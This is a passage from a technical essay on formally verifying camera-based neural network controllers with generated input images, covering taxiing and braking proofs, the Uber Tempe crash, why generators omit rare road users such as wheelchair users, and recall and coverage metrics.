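
The method of Katz and colleagues overestimates where the aircraft can go, for two reasons. It combines the most extreme steering angle in a cell with the most extreme heading, even if the two never occur together. It also rounds the result up to whole cells at every step. Cai, Fan and Bak reduced both errors in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* (2025). They analysed the equations of motion together with the joined network, which preserves the connection between position and steering. They also chained several time steps into one large network, so they round only once, at the end.

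On the taxiing problem, this shrank the final region around the centreline from 661 cells to 240. The older method took 22 seconds to settle in the paper's run, not 16, and the paper does not explain the difference. Chaining two steps raised the computing time from 51 hours to 3,955 hours.

The second problem is emergency braking. A car approaches a stopped vehicle and must stop before hitting it. A network estimates the distance 20 times a second from a 32×32-pixel camera image. A grid of 10,000 cells covers distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second.

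Here the rounding makes the older method useless. In the cell where the car is about 60 metres away and moves at less than 0.3 metres per second, it advances by at most 1.5 centimetres in one step, but rounding up to whole cells puts it up to 60 centimetres closer. Over repeated steps, the calculated position reaches the obstacle, so the proof fails even for a car that has almost stopped. With one step at a time, Cai and colleagues could not prove any cell safe. Chaining two steps gave 384 safe cells, and chaining three gave 2,669. Simulations found collisions from 3,463 cells, and the remaining 3,868 stayed undecided.

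Slowing the controller to five decisions per second made it easier to verify but slightly worse at driving. The undecided share fell from 39% to 3.5%, while the car collided from slightly more cells.

Akinwande and colleagues later settled every cell of the grey-image problem, using the same generator. They trace motion forwards from the start and danger backwards from the collision, and they subdivide the difficult cells. The table compares the results. In the cells the table leaves out, simulations found a collision.

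| Study | Images (32×32) | Decisions per second | Latent variables | Proved safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | grey | 20 | 4 | 27% | 39% |
| Cai and colleagues | colour | 10 | 4 | 57% | 8% |
| Akinwande and colleagues | grey | 20 | 4 | 65% | 0% |
| Akinwande and colleagues | colour | 20 | 1 | 47% | 18% |

Most of the collisions in the remaining third or so of the cells would happen with any controller. The car in the model can slow down by at most 7.93 metres per second every second, so it needs 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. By this calculation, a collision is unavoidable from about 32% of the starting states.

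The proofs limit each of the four latent variables to ±0.01, while the network description in the longer version of the paper by Cai and colleagues gives them a standard normal distribution. If the generator was trained that way, the proofs cover about four in every billion of the combinations drawn in training. In that case, the car ahead probably looks almost the same in every image the proofs cover at a given distance.

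Akinwande and colleagues also criticise such latent variables because they have no physical meaning, so nobody can tell which conditions a range of them represents. For the colour images, the group trained a generator whose only latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. A proof over this range covers every sun height in it, to the extent that the generator draws them correctly. The generator has about 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.9 million in the colour GAN, and reproduces unseen simulator images better. After 550 hours of computing on a graphics processor, the group had not yet analysed most of the cells that remain undecided.

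Leaving out latent variables allows larger images. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Yuang Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a generator that draws one grey 96×96-pixel image per state. Within 800 seconds, the method settled 92% of a small set of starting states for a controller that balances a pole on a cart, but only 44% for a braking car. Each proof covers 20 time steps. The group concedes that the generator may not handle large changes in lighting well.

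They also trained the generator to produce images that the controller reacts to as it does to the originals. When they gave this goal too much weight, the images became much less accurate, but the controller's behaviour hardly changed. They say the generator then fits the controller rather than the camera. It would therefore be a poor way to test a different controller.

At the other extreme, *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) uses ten latent variables to generate 8×16-pixel driving images, but its guarantees are partly probabilistic.

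So proofs about moving vehicles now cover colour images of up to 32×32 pixels, or larger grey ones if only the vehicle's state varies. The tasks are following a runway and stopping behind a single vehicle. Neither involves a pedestrian, who would be hard to make out at these sizes. With a 90-degree field of view, a person 1.7 metres tall and twelve metres away is about two pixels high in a 32×32 image.

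### Residual assurance

Katz and colleagues prove that their controller keeps a simulated aircraft on the runway from a large set of starting positions, for every 8×16 image that their generator can produce with latent variables within ±0.8. The guarantee carries over to a real aircraft that moves as the equations describe if the real camera images always lead to steering angles within the bounds for the current cell. The generator does not have to reproduce every camera image exactly, because the proof uses the images only to compute those bounds. Engineers could test the assumption about steering angles on recorded taxi runs, but only for the light and weather in the recordings. The group compared the generator with a simulator and did not test the assumption on a real camera.

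The braking proofs cover the images that a generator can draw of one stopped vehicle. The images hardly vary in the grey version, while the colour version allows any height of the sun. The proofs too assume, without proof, that the generator's images match those from a real camera, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. Akinwande and colleagues add that they have not ruled out rounding errors in the software that computes their bounds.

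A proof of this kind for a pedestrian detector would have the same limit as one about a full driving simulator, but it is harder to check which pedestrians the generator leaves out. Engineers can search a simulator's files for a wheelchair model, but a generator has no list of the things it can produce.

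## The argument that the gap only moves

For a pedestrian detector, the assumption that generated images match real ones looks about as hard to establish as the original requirement. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a general version of this argument in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. The talk criticises a proposal to prove AI systems safe relative to a "world model", a mathematical description of their surroundings. Hatfield-Dodds objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model is accurate enough.

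Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several and objects to overclaiming. The objection also applies well beyond road traffic. When NASA engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, they ruled out certain bugs in the code but proved nothing about the physical process of landing. The objection can be made precise for input models, which are a narrow kind of world model.

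### The steps of the argument

Let $R$ be the set of real camera images that contain a pedestrian, taken under the system's operating conditions (the declared places, weather, speeds and road users for which it is meant to work). As before, $S$ is the set of scene parameters and $g(S)$ the set of images that the input model can produce. For a learned generator, $s$ here includes the latent variables. The argument then runs as follows:

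1. The proof establishes that the network is right about every image in $g(S)$.
2. The safety requirement is about every image in $R$.
3. To carry the proof over, engineers need a bridge. Each image in $R$ must lie close to a generated image with the same true label, and the network must stay correct over that distance.
4. The bridge is a claim about every member of $R$, so proving it takes a mathematical definition of $R$.
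5. Nobody has such a definition.
6. Checking the input model against a second model does not help, because the second model needs its own bridge to $R$.
7. So engineers are no closer to meeting the requirement than they were without the input model.

The bridge has two halves. Let $d$ be some measure of distance between images, $\delta$ the largest distance allowed, and $y$ the true label, such as the number and positions of the pedestrians. For a real image, $y(x)$ is whatever stood in front of the camera. For a generated image, $y(s)$ follows from the scene parameters. The first half is about the input model:

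$$\forall x \in R\ \ \exists s \in S:\quad d(x, g(s)) \le \delta\ \text{ and }\ y(x) = y(s)$$

The second half is about the network:

$$\forall s \in S\ \ \forall x':\quad d(x', g(s)) \le \delta\ \Rightarrow\ f(x') \text{ is correct for } y(s)$$

The two halves together imply the requirement. For any real image $x$, the first half guarantees a scene $s$ that looks nearly the same and has the same label. The second half then guarantees that the network's answer to $x$ is correct for that label.

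The second half does not involve $R$. It is local robustness around every generated image instead of around one photograph, and a verifier could in principle prove it. But $x'$ may differ from $g(s)$ at every pixel, so the verifier has to handle all the pixels again, which the input model was supposed to avoid. In the taxiing and braking proofs, $\delta$ is zero.

A good value for $\delta$ is also hard to find. If it is tiny, hardly any real image is within $\delta$ of a generated one, and if it is large, no network can satisfy the second half. Suppose a woman in a dark coat at night differs from the road behind her by less than $\delta$ at every pixel. An image of the same street without her is then within $\delta$ of the image with her, and the network would have to find her in both. If $d$ compares pixels, there may be no value of $\delta$ that works for both halves. Engineers could choose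 a $d$ that compares something more meaningful, but they would then have to justify that choice.

Step 4 is difficult because of the first half, which begins "for every $x$ in $R$". A weaker bridge must still hold for every $x$ in $R$. The taxiing proof, for example, only requires steering angles to stay within the computed bounds, but they must do so for every real image.

Step 6 starts a regress. Suppose engineers build a more detailed simulator $g_2$ and prove that $g$ comes within $\delta_1$ of every image $g_2$ can produce, with matching labels. This is an ordinary mathematical statement because both sets of images have definitions. If $g_2$ also comes within $\delta_2$ of every real image, then $g$ comes within $\delta_1 + \delta_2$. But this assumption about $g_2$ has the same form as the original claim about $g$ and is again about $R$. The taxiing work is a small example, since its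 generator imitates a flight simulator that still has to match an airport. In practice, engineers end the regress with a finite set of recordings from a real camera.

### Omitted cases, wrong labels and impossible extras

If a real image has no generated neighbour, the input model omits it. The proof is still valid but does not apply to that image. The network may still handle the image correctly, but nobody has verified that it will.

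A wrong label is worse. The model generates an image that looks like the real one, but its scene parameters $s$ describe a different scene. The verifier treats $s$ as the truth, so it checks that the network gives the wrong answer. If the proof succeeds and extends over the distance $\delta$, the network is guaranteed to be wrong about the real image. Engineers get a warning only if the model also generates the image with the right label, because no network can then satisfy both requirements and the proof fails.

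Generated images that could not occur in reality can cause false alarms, but they do not invalidate the proof, because the bridge does not require every generated image to have a real counterpart. Defenders of input models use this to argue that a model can be inaccurate as long as it includes too much rather than too little, but a model with any number of extra images can still omit a real one.

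### A simulator of walking people

Suppose a simulator draws one pedestrian with three settings: a height between 1 and 2 metres, one of 40 outfits, and a pose from the walking cycle. A verifier proves that a network detects the pedestrian at every combination of settings. The proof covers combinations that a test designer would probably never try, such as a person 1.43 metres tall in a yellow raincoat, in mid-stride. It also covers some that hardly exist, such as a one-metre-tall person with an adult's build, but these do not invalidate the proof.

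A wheelchair user crosses the real street. Her head is about 1.3 metres above the ground, and two large wheels hide part of her body. Changing the simulator's height setting to 1.3 metres produces a child on foot. No other setting produces anything similar to her, so the simulator omits her.

CARLA, a popular open-source driving simulator, had 28 pedestrian models (22 adults and six children) but no wheelchairs or canes when Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021) set out to extend it in *X-World*. They added 28 models of these aids and tested existing networks on the result. A network trained on COCO, a large collection of photographs, scored 30.2 out of 100 at outlining ordinary pedestrians in the simulator, but only 8.9 for wheelchair users. A proof about the original 28 pedestrians could not have revealed this weakness.

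Adding wheelchairs to the simulator helps, but the proof then covers only the simulator's wheelchairs. A network trained on simulated wheelchair users scored 38.0 on them in unfamiliar simulated towns, and 26.0 when the wheelchair and cane designs were also unfamiliar. On 383 real images, the COCO network scored 22.5 for wheelchair users, but only 5.1 after further training on simulated images alone. These results concern training, not proofs, but they suggest that a simulated wheelchair user can have the right label and still differ too much from a real one for the proof to apply to both.

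Suppose the designers give one of the simulated pedestrians a bicycle to push, and the software labels anyone with a bicycle as a cyclist. The simulator now draws the pedestrian well, but the verifier proves that the network gives her the wrong label, "cyclist".

Whether this is an error depends on the labelling convention. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Omran and colleagues (2016) told their annotators to label people pushing a bicycle as "person" and wheelchair users as "rider", the same as cyclists and people on horseback. This may partly explain why a network trained on Cityscapes scored only 1.2 for wheelchair users in the test by Zhang and colleagues, which counted them as persons. In the *nuScenes* (2020) detection task, adults, children and police officers all count as pedestrians, but wheelchair users and strollers count as "void", because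 the task drops classes with fewer than 10,000 annotations.

These datasets therefore differ on who belongs in $R$ before anyone has built an input model. People can settle this part of the perception specification gap without mathematics by deciding who counts as a pedestrian, but that decision would not specify what all those pedestrians look like to a camera.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away, but the software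 never classified her as a pedestrian. The table condenses the agency's timeline.

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stays still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other in turn | switches between the two |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stays still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
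| 1.5 | other | stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Instead, it predicted her path from the new label, assuming that a bicycle in a traffic lane would normally follow the lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. By the time the software predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding it would have required harder braking than the software's limits allowed. The software then delayed braking for one second to guard against false alarms. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h).

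The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because its design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The analysis in the final report instead attributes the failure to identify her to the general difficulty of the task, and says separately that the system could identify pedestrians but did not expect them to cross away from a crosswalk. So the omission clearly affected the prediction of her path, but its part in the misclassification is less certain.

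The Uber case did not depend on a formal proof, but a proof could have had the same gap. Suppose Uber had built a simulator that also assumed every pedestrian would be at a crosswalk, and had proved its system safe for everything the simulator could produce. The proof could have been valid without covering the woman the car hit, because she was crossing elsewhere.

This omission did not come from any difficulty in defining pedestrians. In a simulator, engineers could have included people crossing away from crosswalks by widening one range, the places where a pedestrian may cross. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators reported occasionally meeting such people, and its training prepared operators for them. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated. However, the agency gave the probable cause as the operator's failure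 to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

Volvo, which made the car, also simulated how its standard emergency braking would have responded in the crash had Uber not switched it off. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. But Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the simulation tested the timing and the brakes, not whether the car would recognise her. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the scene on a closed course with a real car and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably. This is direct evidence about perception, but only for one known case and with a dummy instead of a person.

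### Testing the argument

Steps 1 to 6 show only that nobody can currently prove the requirement for all of $R$, which is a narrower conclusion than step 7. Whether an input model brings engineers any closer also depends on what they can learn without a proof and how much work that takes.

Step 4 is right about proof, but engineers can learn a good deal about $R$ without defining it. Zhang and colleagues found 264 wheelchair users in images and videos from the internet by looking. Cordts and colleagues define a person as a human who would "primarily rely on their legs to move". An annotator can apply this rule at a glance, but a verifier can't, because the rule refers to legs and a verifier works with pixel values. Since people can recognise pedestrians, engineers can collect members of $R$ one at a time and check whether the input model has a close match for each. With random samples, they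 can also bound the share of $R$ that the model lacks.

A finite sample still cannot establish the bridge for every image, and existing samples include few of the cases most likely to be omitted. Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, labelled more than 90,000 people in six well-known datasets and found that children and wheelchair users were extremely underrepresented. KITTI, which they call by far the most widely used, was recorded in and around a single German city in dry daylight, so a simulator could match every image in it without ever having rendered rain.

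A single counterexample can refute a claim of coverage. For example, one photograph of a wheelchair user shows that a simulator of walking people does not cover $R$. This testability counts against step 7, because a claim that has survived many tests it could have failed is worth more than one nobody can test. The gain is modest, though, because a photograph in which the network misses somebody shows just as easily that the network fails the original requirement. The input model can make an earlier warning possible, because a photograph can reveal an omission from the model even if the current network handles that photograph correctly.

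A photograph $x$ refutes the claim only if no setting produces a close match with the right label. This is obvious for a wheelchair. For an unusual coat, engineers may have to search all of $S$, but the search is a well-defined problem. The refutation is useless if nobody acts on it. Uber's operators had encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, but the design still did not account for them.

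Engineers can also find omissions by inspecting a simulator's parameters, without the definition of $R$ that step 4 demands. For example, they can notice that CARLA has no wheelchairs. Inspection also takes less work than listing test cases. If a simulator has ten settings with ten values each, there are ten billion combinations to test but only 100 values to read. A simulator that includes white trucks and bright skies also includes the combination that worried Girard-Satabin and colleagues, but it omits anything that depends on a setting nobody thought of. Inspection helps much less with a learned generator.

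The strongest point against step 7 is probably that one input model can serve many networks, because the first half of the bridge doesn't mention $f$. A company with 20 versions of a detector could gather evidence about $R$ once and then let a computer attempt 20 proofs. This saves a lot compared with 20 rounds of road tests, but less compared with labelled photographs, which engineers can also reuse. They have to gather new evidence if they change the camera or move to another country, because either change alters $R$. The saving also disappears if they measure closeness by how one network responds.

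Steps 3 to 5 still hold because the shared bridge remains unproved. Sharing it also adds a risk. If the model omits wheelchair users, none of the 20 proofs covers them, and engineers who rely on the proofs may overlook the same weakness in every version.

Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent their time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or would not be a problem. In Tempe, a short list might have been enough, since Uber already knew that people crossed away from crosswalks. A list can also include dangers that no simulator can draw, such as an operator looking at her phone. But somebody has to think of the wheelchair in either case, and a list does not cover the billions of combinations. Engineers could use the list to decide which settings the simulator needs.

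## Why generators leave out rare cases

A learned generator can omit wheelchair users even if they appear in its training images, because training and sampling both favour common images. How this happens depends partly on the kind of generator.

### What adversarial training rewards

In a GAN, the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is real. The two networks compete over one quantity, which the discriminator tries to raise and the generator $g$ tries to lower:

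$$\min_g \max_D\ \ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log(1 - D(g(z)))\big]$$

Here $x$ is a training image and $z$ the latent variables. The generator appears only in the second term, which averages over the images it produces. It improves its score by making those images more convincing, and nothing directly penalizes it for images it never makes. A perfect discriminator would still force it to match the mix of training images, because it would detect that walking pedestrians were more common among the generated images than the real ones. Real discriminators are imperfect, however, and *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) describes how a GAN can settle on a few convincing kinds of image and "silently" drop others, which it calls the central concern with adversarial training. The taxiing generator that lost the dashes of the centreline is a small example.

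*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) compared the objects in photographs of churches with those in images from a GAN trained on them. People, cars and fences took up less of the generated images than of the photographs. A church with nobody in front of it probably still looks convincing, but people and cars are the most important objects for a driving generator to include.

Most newer image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. During training, the network receives a training image with added noise $\epsilon$ and has to predict that noise. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Its training loss averages the prediction error over all $P$ training images:

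$$L = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\ \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^{i}, t)\rVert^2$$

where $x_t^i$ is image $i$ at noise level $t$ and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction. Every training image counts, so ignoring wheelchair users has a cost. But if they appear in one image in 100,000, they contribute about that share of the average, and the network may gain more from a tiny improvement on ordinary pedestrians.

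Diffusion models and their relatives have no discriminator, but they can also lose whole kinds of image. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) shows this for flows trained on artificial clusters of data. In *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (2025), a simple diffusion model lost variety because its architecture did not suit the data, and a second model trained on its output had even less variety.

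### Too few examples

Scarce data affect every kind of generator. Suppose there are 1,000 rare kinds of road user, each appearing in one street image in a million. In a million independently chosen images, each kind has a 37% chance of never appearing, so about 370 kinds would be missing. A million frames recorded from a car would miss more, because neighbouring frames show the same people.

Chen, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Conditional—Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model*, studied the kinds that do appear. They trained diffusion models on two collections in which a minority of classes have most of the images. The scores below are FIDs, which measure the statistical difference between generated and real images, so lower is better.

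| Classes | Share of training images | Objects (TinyImageNet-LT) | Places (Places-LT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common third | about 80% | 21.3 | 19.3 |
| Middle third | about 17% | 33.3 | 20.3 |
| Rarest third | about 3% | 40.1 | 23.7 |

A shortage of examples explains much of the model's trouble with the rarest objects. When the model trained on a balanced version of the object collection, its score for the same classes improved from 40.1 to 25.6 (lower is better). The rarest objects might also be harder to draw.

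Chen and colleagues also propose a remedy that pushes generated images apart from each other and lets rare classes borrow from common ones in the early steps of noise removal. On larger images, where the class "red wine" had only 13 training examples, it improved the score for rare classes from 33.9 to 22.5 (lower is better). Recall, which estimates the share of real images that the generator can approximate, fell slightly from 18.6% to 17.3%, but it covers all classes, so variety within the rare ones may still have grown. In shorter runs, a stronger version raised recall from 19.1% to 29.4% but made the images somewhat less realistic. The group chose a weaker version because it scored better on overall quality.

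Another idea is to replace the Gaussian noise that diffusion models normally use with heavy-tailed noise, which produces extreme values more often and might help a model reach rare data. *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?* (Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello, 2026) compares error bounds for one model of each type. As the number of steps $T$ grows, the error from starting with pure noise shrinks like $e^{-cT}$ in the heavy-tailed model, where $c$ is a positive constant, and only like $T^{-1/2}$ in the Gaussian one. But the heavy-tailed model's training errors add up in proportion to $T$ and can cancel this advantage.

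They then removed images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, until the largest class had ten times as many images as the smallest. They used a classifier to measure how often each model produced acceptable images of the rare classes, relative to how often those classes appear in real test images. An ordinary Gaussian diffusion model reached 56.3%, or 46.5% with a different sampling method. Two heavy-tailed models reached only 11.3% and 5.6%.

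Cherkaoui and colleagues trained each final model only once, and they note that class frequencies alone are not enough to diagnose mode collapse. Heavy-tailed models recovered extreme values when each data point was a single number, the size of a wildfire. For images, the evidence is against heavy-tailed models, and even the best model produced little more than half of the rare images it should have.

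### Copying instead of varying

Even when a generator includes a rare case, it may only be copying a training image. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, explain when to expect this. A diffusion model trained perfectly on a finite set of images places a small bump of probability on each one. Where the bumps overlap, the model can produce new images between them.

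Let $p(x)$ be the share of real images that lie within some small distance of an image $x$. With $P$ training images, the expected number near $x$ is $P\,p(x)$. In their simplified model, which becomes exact for images with very many pixels, the outcome depends on this number:

$$P\,p(x) \ll 1:\ \text{copies} \qquad\qquad P\,p(x) \gg 1:\ \text{new variations}$$

Tests on small photographs agreed with the theory. As the training set grew, copying persisted longest where images were sparse. It was also more common in classes with more varied images. Pedestrians are probably such a class, since they differ in clothing, posture and what they carry.

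*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence for a different order. Diffusion models trained on 20,000 artificial strings built from fixed rules copied strings made of common parts first and rare strings later. Before they copied whole strings, they produced the common parts too often. The same pattern appeared in image data. The two results may be compatible, because Merger and Goldt looked at how isolated an example is, while Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues looked at how common its parts are and followed the copying over time. Neither result is encouraging for rare cases, because a model that stops training early may favour common features, and one that trains for longer may copy.

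A generator that copies its training images could easily mislead engineers who check it before using it in a proof. They might ask for a wheelchair user and get a convincing image, even though the generator can draw only that one wheelchair, from nearly the same angle.

### Settings that favour typical images

Users can also lose variety after training, by choosing settings that make images look better. One common setting for diffusion models is classifier guidance, in which a classifier steers each step towards images it recognises as the requested class $y$. The model then draws from

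$$\tilde p(x \mid y)\ \propto\ p(x \mid y)\; p(y \mid x)^{s}$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the classifier's confidence and $s$ the strength of the guidance. Suppose the classifier is 95% confident that a walking adult is a pedestrian, but only 50% confident about a wheelchair user. With $s = 10$, the wheelchair user becomes $(0.95/0.5)^{10}$, or about 600, times rarer relative to the adult than in the unguided model.

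Singh, Verma and Ojha (2026), in *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models*, reversed classifier guidance to steer towards images that are less typical according to the classifier. Recall rose, but stronger settings made the images less realistic, so they added a second form of guidance to compensate. GANs have a similar trade-off. In the taxiing study, for example, Katz and colleagues narrowed the range of latent variables to remove flawed images.

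A search can find images that a generator rarely produces at random. *StressDream* (2026) searched a video generator for rare driving events, such as a collision or a pedestrian crossing. A 20-step guided search of the starting noise found better matches than the best of 40 random samples, though it needed a description of the event first. In verification, a proof over all latent values covers rare images as well as common ones, but a proof limited to the most typical images, as in VeriFlow, can leave the rare ones out.

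### Missing concepts in four image generators

Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for omissions without choosing the concepts by hand. They trained a network to break images down into 32,000 recurring visual features, which they call concepts. They then took 10,000 images with captions from the internet and had four diffusion models draw a new image for each caption. For each concept $k$, they compared its average strength $\xi_k$ in the generated images $x'$ and the natural images $x$:

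$$\delta(k) = \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[\xi_k(x')] - \mathbb{E}[\xi_k(x)]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps the difference to a value between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means the concept is equally strong in both. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if $\delta$ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9.

The paper reports the shape of the distribution rather than a percentage of suppressed concepts. In all four models the distribution leaned towards suppression, with skewness between −0.23 and −0.54 (a symmetrical distribution has zero skewness). Rare concepts tended to have larger errors than common ones.

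The suppressed concepts include some ordinary things. All four models failed to reproduce the plain white areas of documents. Kandinsky had trouble with bird feeders and Stable Diffusion 1.5 with shiny DVDs. To check these two cases, the group generated five images for each of 50 prompts per object. Each model generally failed to draw the complete object it had trouble with, but could draw the other model's problem object.

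A second generator can therefore fill some gaps, but probably not all of them. The $\delta$ values for Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated at 0.82 with those for the closely related version 2.1, and at 0.41 and 0.46 with those for the other two models. All four date from 2022 and 2023, so newer generators may have different gaps. The method also can't detect a missing concept that its network fails to represent, and 10,000 images may contain few examples of the rarest things on a road.

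### What driving generators distort

A driving world model generates what a car's sensors might record next, given the car's movements and often a list of nearby objects. The evidence of these models' errors is mostly examples, and little of it shows which road users they leave out.

*Orbis* (2025) reports that earlier driving models did well on straight roads but often produced blurred images during turns. *PEDRA* (2025) tested general video generators, not specialised driving models, and found pedestrians who vanished partway along their path, merged with each other or became unrecognisable. A more recent driving model, *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), produced a horse in city traffic and a snow-covered road at night. These examples show that the model can generate such scenes at least once, but not how many kinds of horse or snow it can generate.

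*M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that generates multi-camera video together with LiDAR scans, which measure distances by laser. The researchers cropped the places in the video where requested objects should appear and had another AI model check for them. It judged the object present in 90.6% of the crops from generated video and 95.4% of those from real video. The researchers excluded crops less than 100 pixels across, so the test provides little evidence about distant pedestrians.

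If a generator leaves a requested pedestrian out of an image, the label for that pedestrian is wrong. Sensor data can have wrong labels too. Cheng and colleagues found that a standard form of guidance systematically shifted the distances in generated LiDAR scans, and replaced it with another.

### The truck full of trees

Cheng and colleagues also tried to add a specific rare object, a truck carrying large trees whose branches hide almost the whole vehicle from behind. Hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings contained fewer than five clips of such a truck, and the group found that general training did not give reliable control over objects this rare.

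They therefore trained a small add-on to the generator, drawing half the examples from the few truck clips and half from ordinary driving. After only a few hundred training steps, the generator could place such trucks in new scenes when given a description and a picture.

To test whether this was useful, they generated 500 ten-second clips and added them to 50,000 real ones used to train an object detector. This raised the number of labelled tree trucks the detector found in the test set from 1 to 69 out of 99, and hardly changed its performance on ordinary objects. The improvement is large, but the 99 labels probably show only a handful of different trucks, and it is unclear from the description of the test whether any of them also appeared in the clips used to adapt the generator.

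Another version of the generator needs no extra training for each case. A user edits the first frame of a video, for example by replacing a bus with a tree truck, and the generator produces the rest of the video from that frame. But the user still has to know what to put in the frame.

Cheng and colleagues write that engineers usually define such rare cases one by one. This weakens a main reason for using a learned generator, whose latent variables were supposed to capture variation that nobody had named. They may capture common variation, such as the colour of a coat, but scarce data, copying and guidance all tend to remove rare variation. Engineers therefore still have to notice that a rare road user is missing, much as they do with a simulator, although adding it may then take only a few clips instead of a hand-built 3D model.

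## Measuring how much a generator covers

A measure of how much a generator leaves out would help engineers who have to notice missing road users themselves. Researchers have proposed more than a dozen such measures. All of them compare a finite set of real images with the generator's output, so engineers can use them without first defining a pedestrian.

### Recall and coverage

In its ideal form, recall is the probability that the generator can produce a randomly chosen real image $x$:

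$$P_{x \sim \text{real}}\big(x \in g(S)\big)$$

This would be close to zero for any generator, because a generated image almost never matches a photograph in every pixel. Practical measures therefore accept a generated image that is close enough, and most of them use nearest neighbours to decide what that means. Take $N$ real images $x_i$ and $M$ generated images $y_j$. Draw a ball around each image that just reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour in its own set, and call the radius $r_k$. Then

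$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{i:\ \lVert x_i - y_j\rVert \le r_k(y_j)\ \text{for some } j\}$$

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{i:\ \lVert x_i - y_j\rVert \le r_k(x_i)\ \text{for some } j\}$$

where # means "the number of". Recall is the share of real images that lie in some generated image's ball. Coverage is the share of real images whose own ball contains a generated image. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed coverage because they found the recall formula, which dates from 2019, unreliable.

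A small example shows why. Suppose a single number describes each image, and images with similar numbers look alike. The real images show adults on foot at 1, 2 and 3 and wheelchair users at 10 and 11. The generator has drawn adults at 1.2, 1.7, 2.4 and 3.3 and a meaningless smear at 16. With $k = 1$, the result is:

| Real image | Lies in a generated image's ball | Has a generated image in its own ball |
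|---|---|---|
| Adult at 1 | yes | yes |
| Adult at 2 | yes | yes |
| Adult at 3 | yes | yes |
| Wheelchair user at 10 | yes (the smear's) | no |
| Wheelchair user at 11 | yes (the smear's) | no |
| **Score** | **recall 100%** | **coverage 60%** |

The smear's nearest generated neighbour is 12.7 away, so the ball around it runs from 3.3 to 28.7 and includes both wheelchair users. Recall is perfect even though the generator has never produced a wheelchair.

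The same effect occurs with real generators. When Naeem and colleagues added distorted images to sets of generated faces and bedrooms, recall rose by more than 11% and 15% respectively, while coverage rose by less than 2%. In *M3-Score*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026) removed 80% of a set of generated brain scans. Recall more than tripled, from 8.6% to 30.8%, because the remaining scans were further apart and so had larger balls. Coverage correctly fell, from 38.4% to 15.2%.

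The balls around real images can also measure realism. Density is the average number of these balls that a generated image falls into, divided by $k$:

$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \#\{i:\ \lVert x_i - y_j\rVert \le r_k(x_i)\}$$

In the example, the score is 7/5, or 1.4. A perfect generator would score 1 on average, so the smear does not show up in the score. Realism matters less for a proof, though, because unrealistic extra images cause only false alarms.

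Even a perfect generator doesn't reach 100% coverage. If the real and generated images come from the same distribution and both sets are large and of equal size, the expected score is

$$1 - \frac{1}{2^k}$$

because each of a real image's $k$ nearest neighbours in the combined set is equally likely to be real or generated, and the ball stays empty only if all $k$ are real. That gives 50% for $k=1$ and 97% for $k=5$, the value Naeem and colleagues recommend. A coverage score therefore means little without its $k$.

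### Rare images in the reference data

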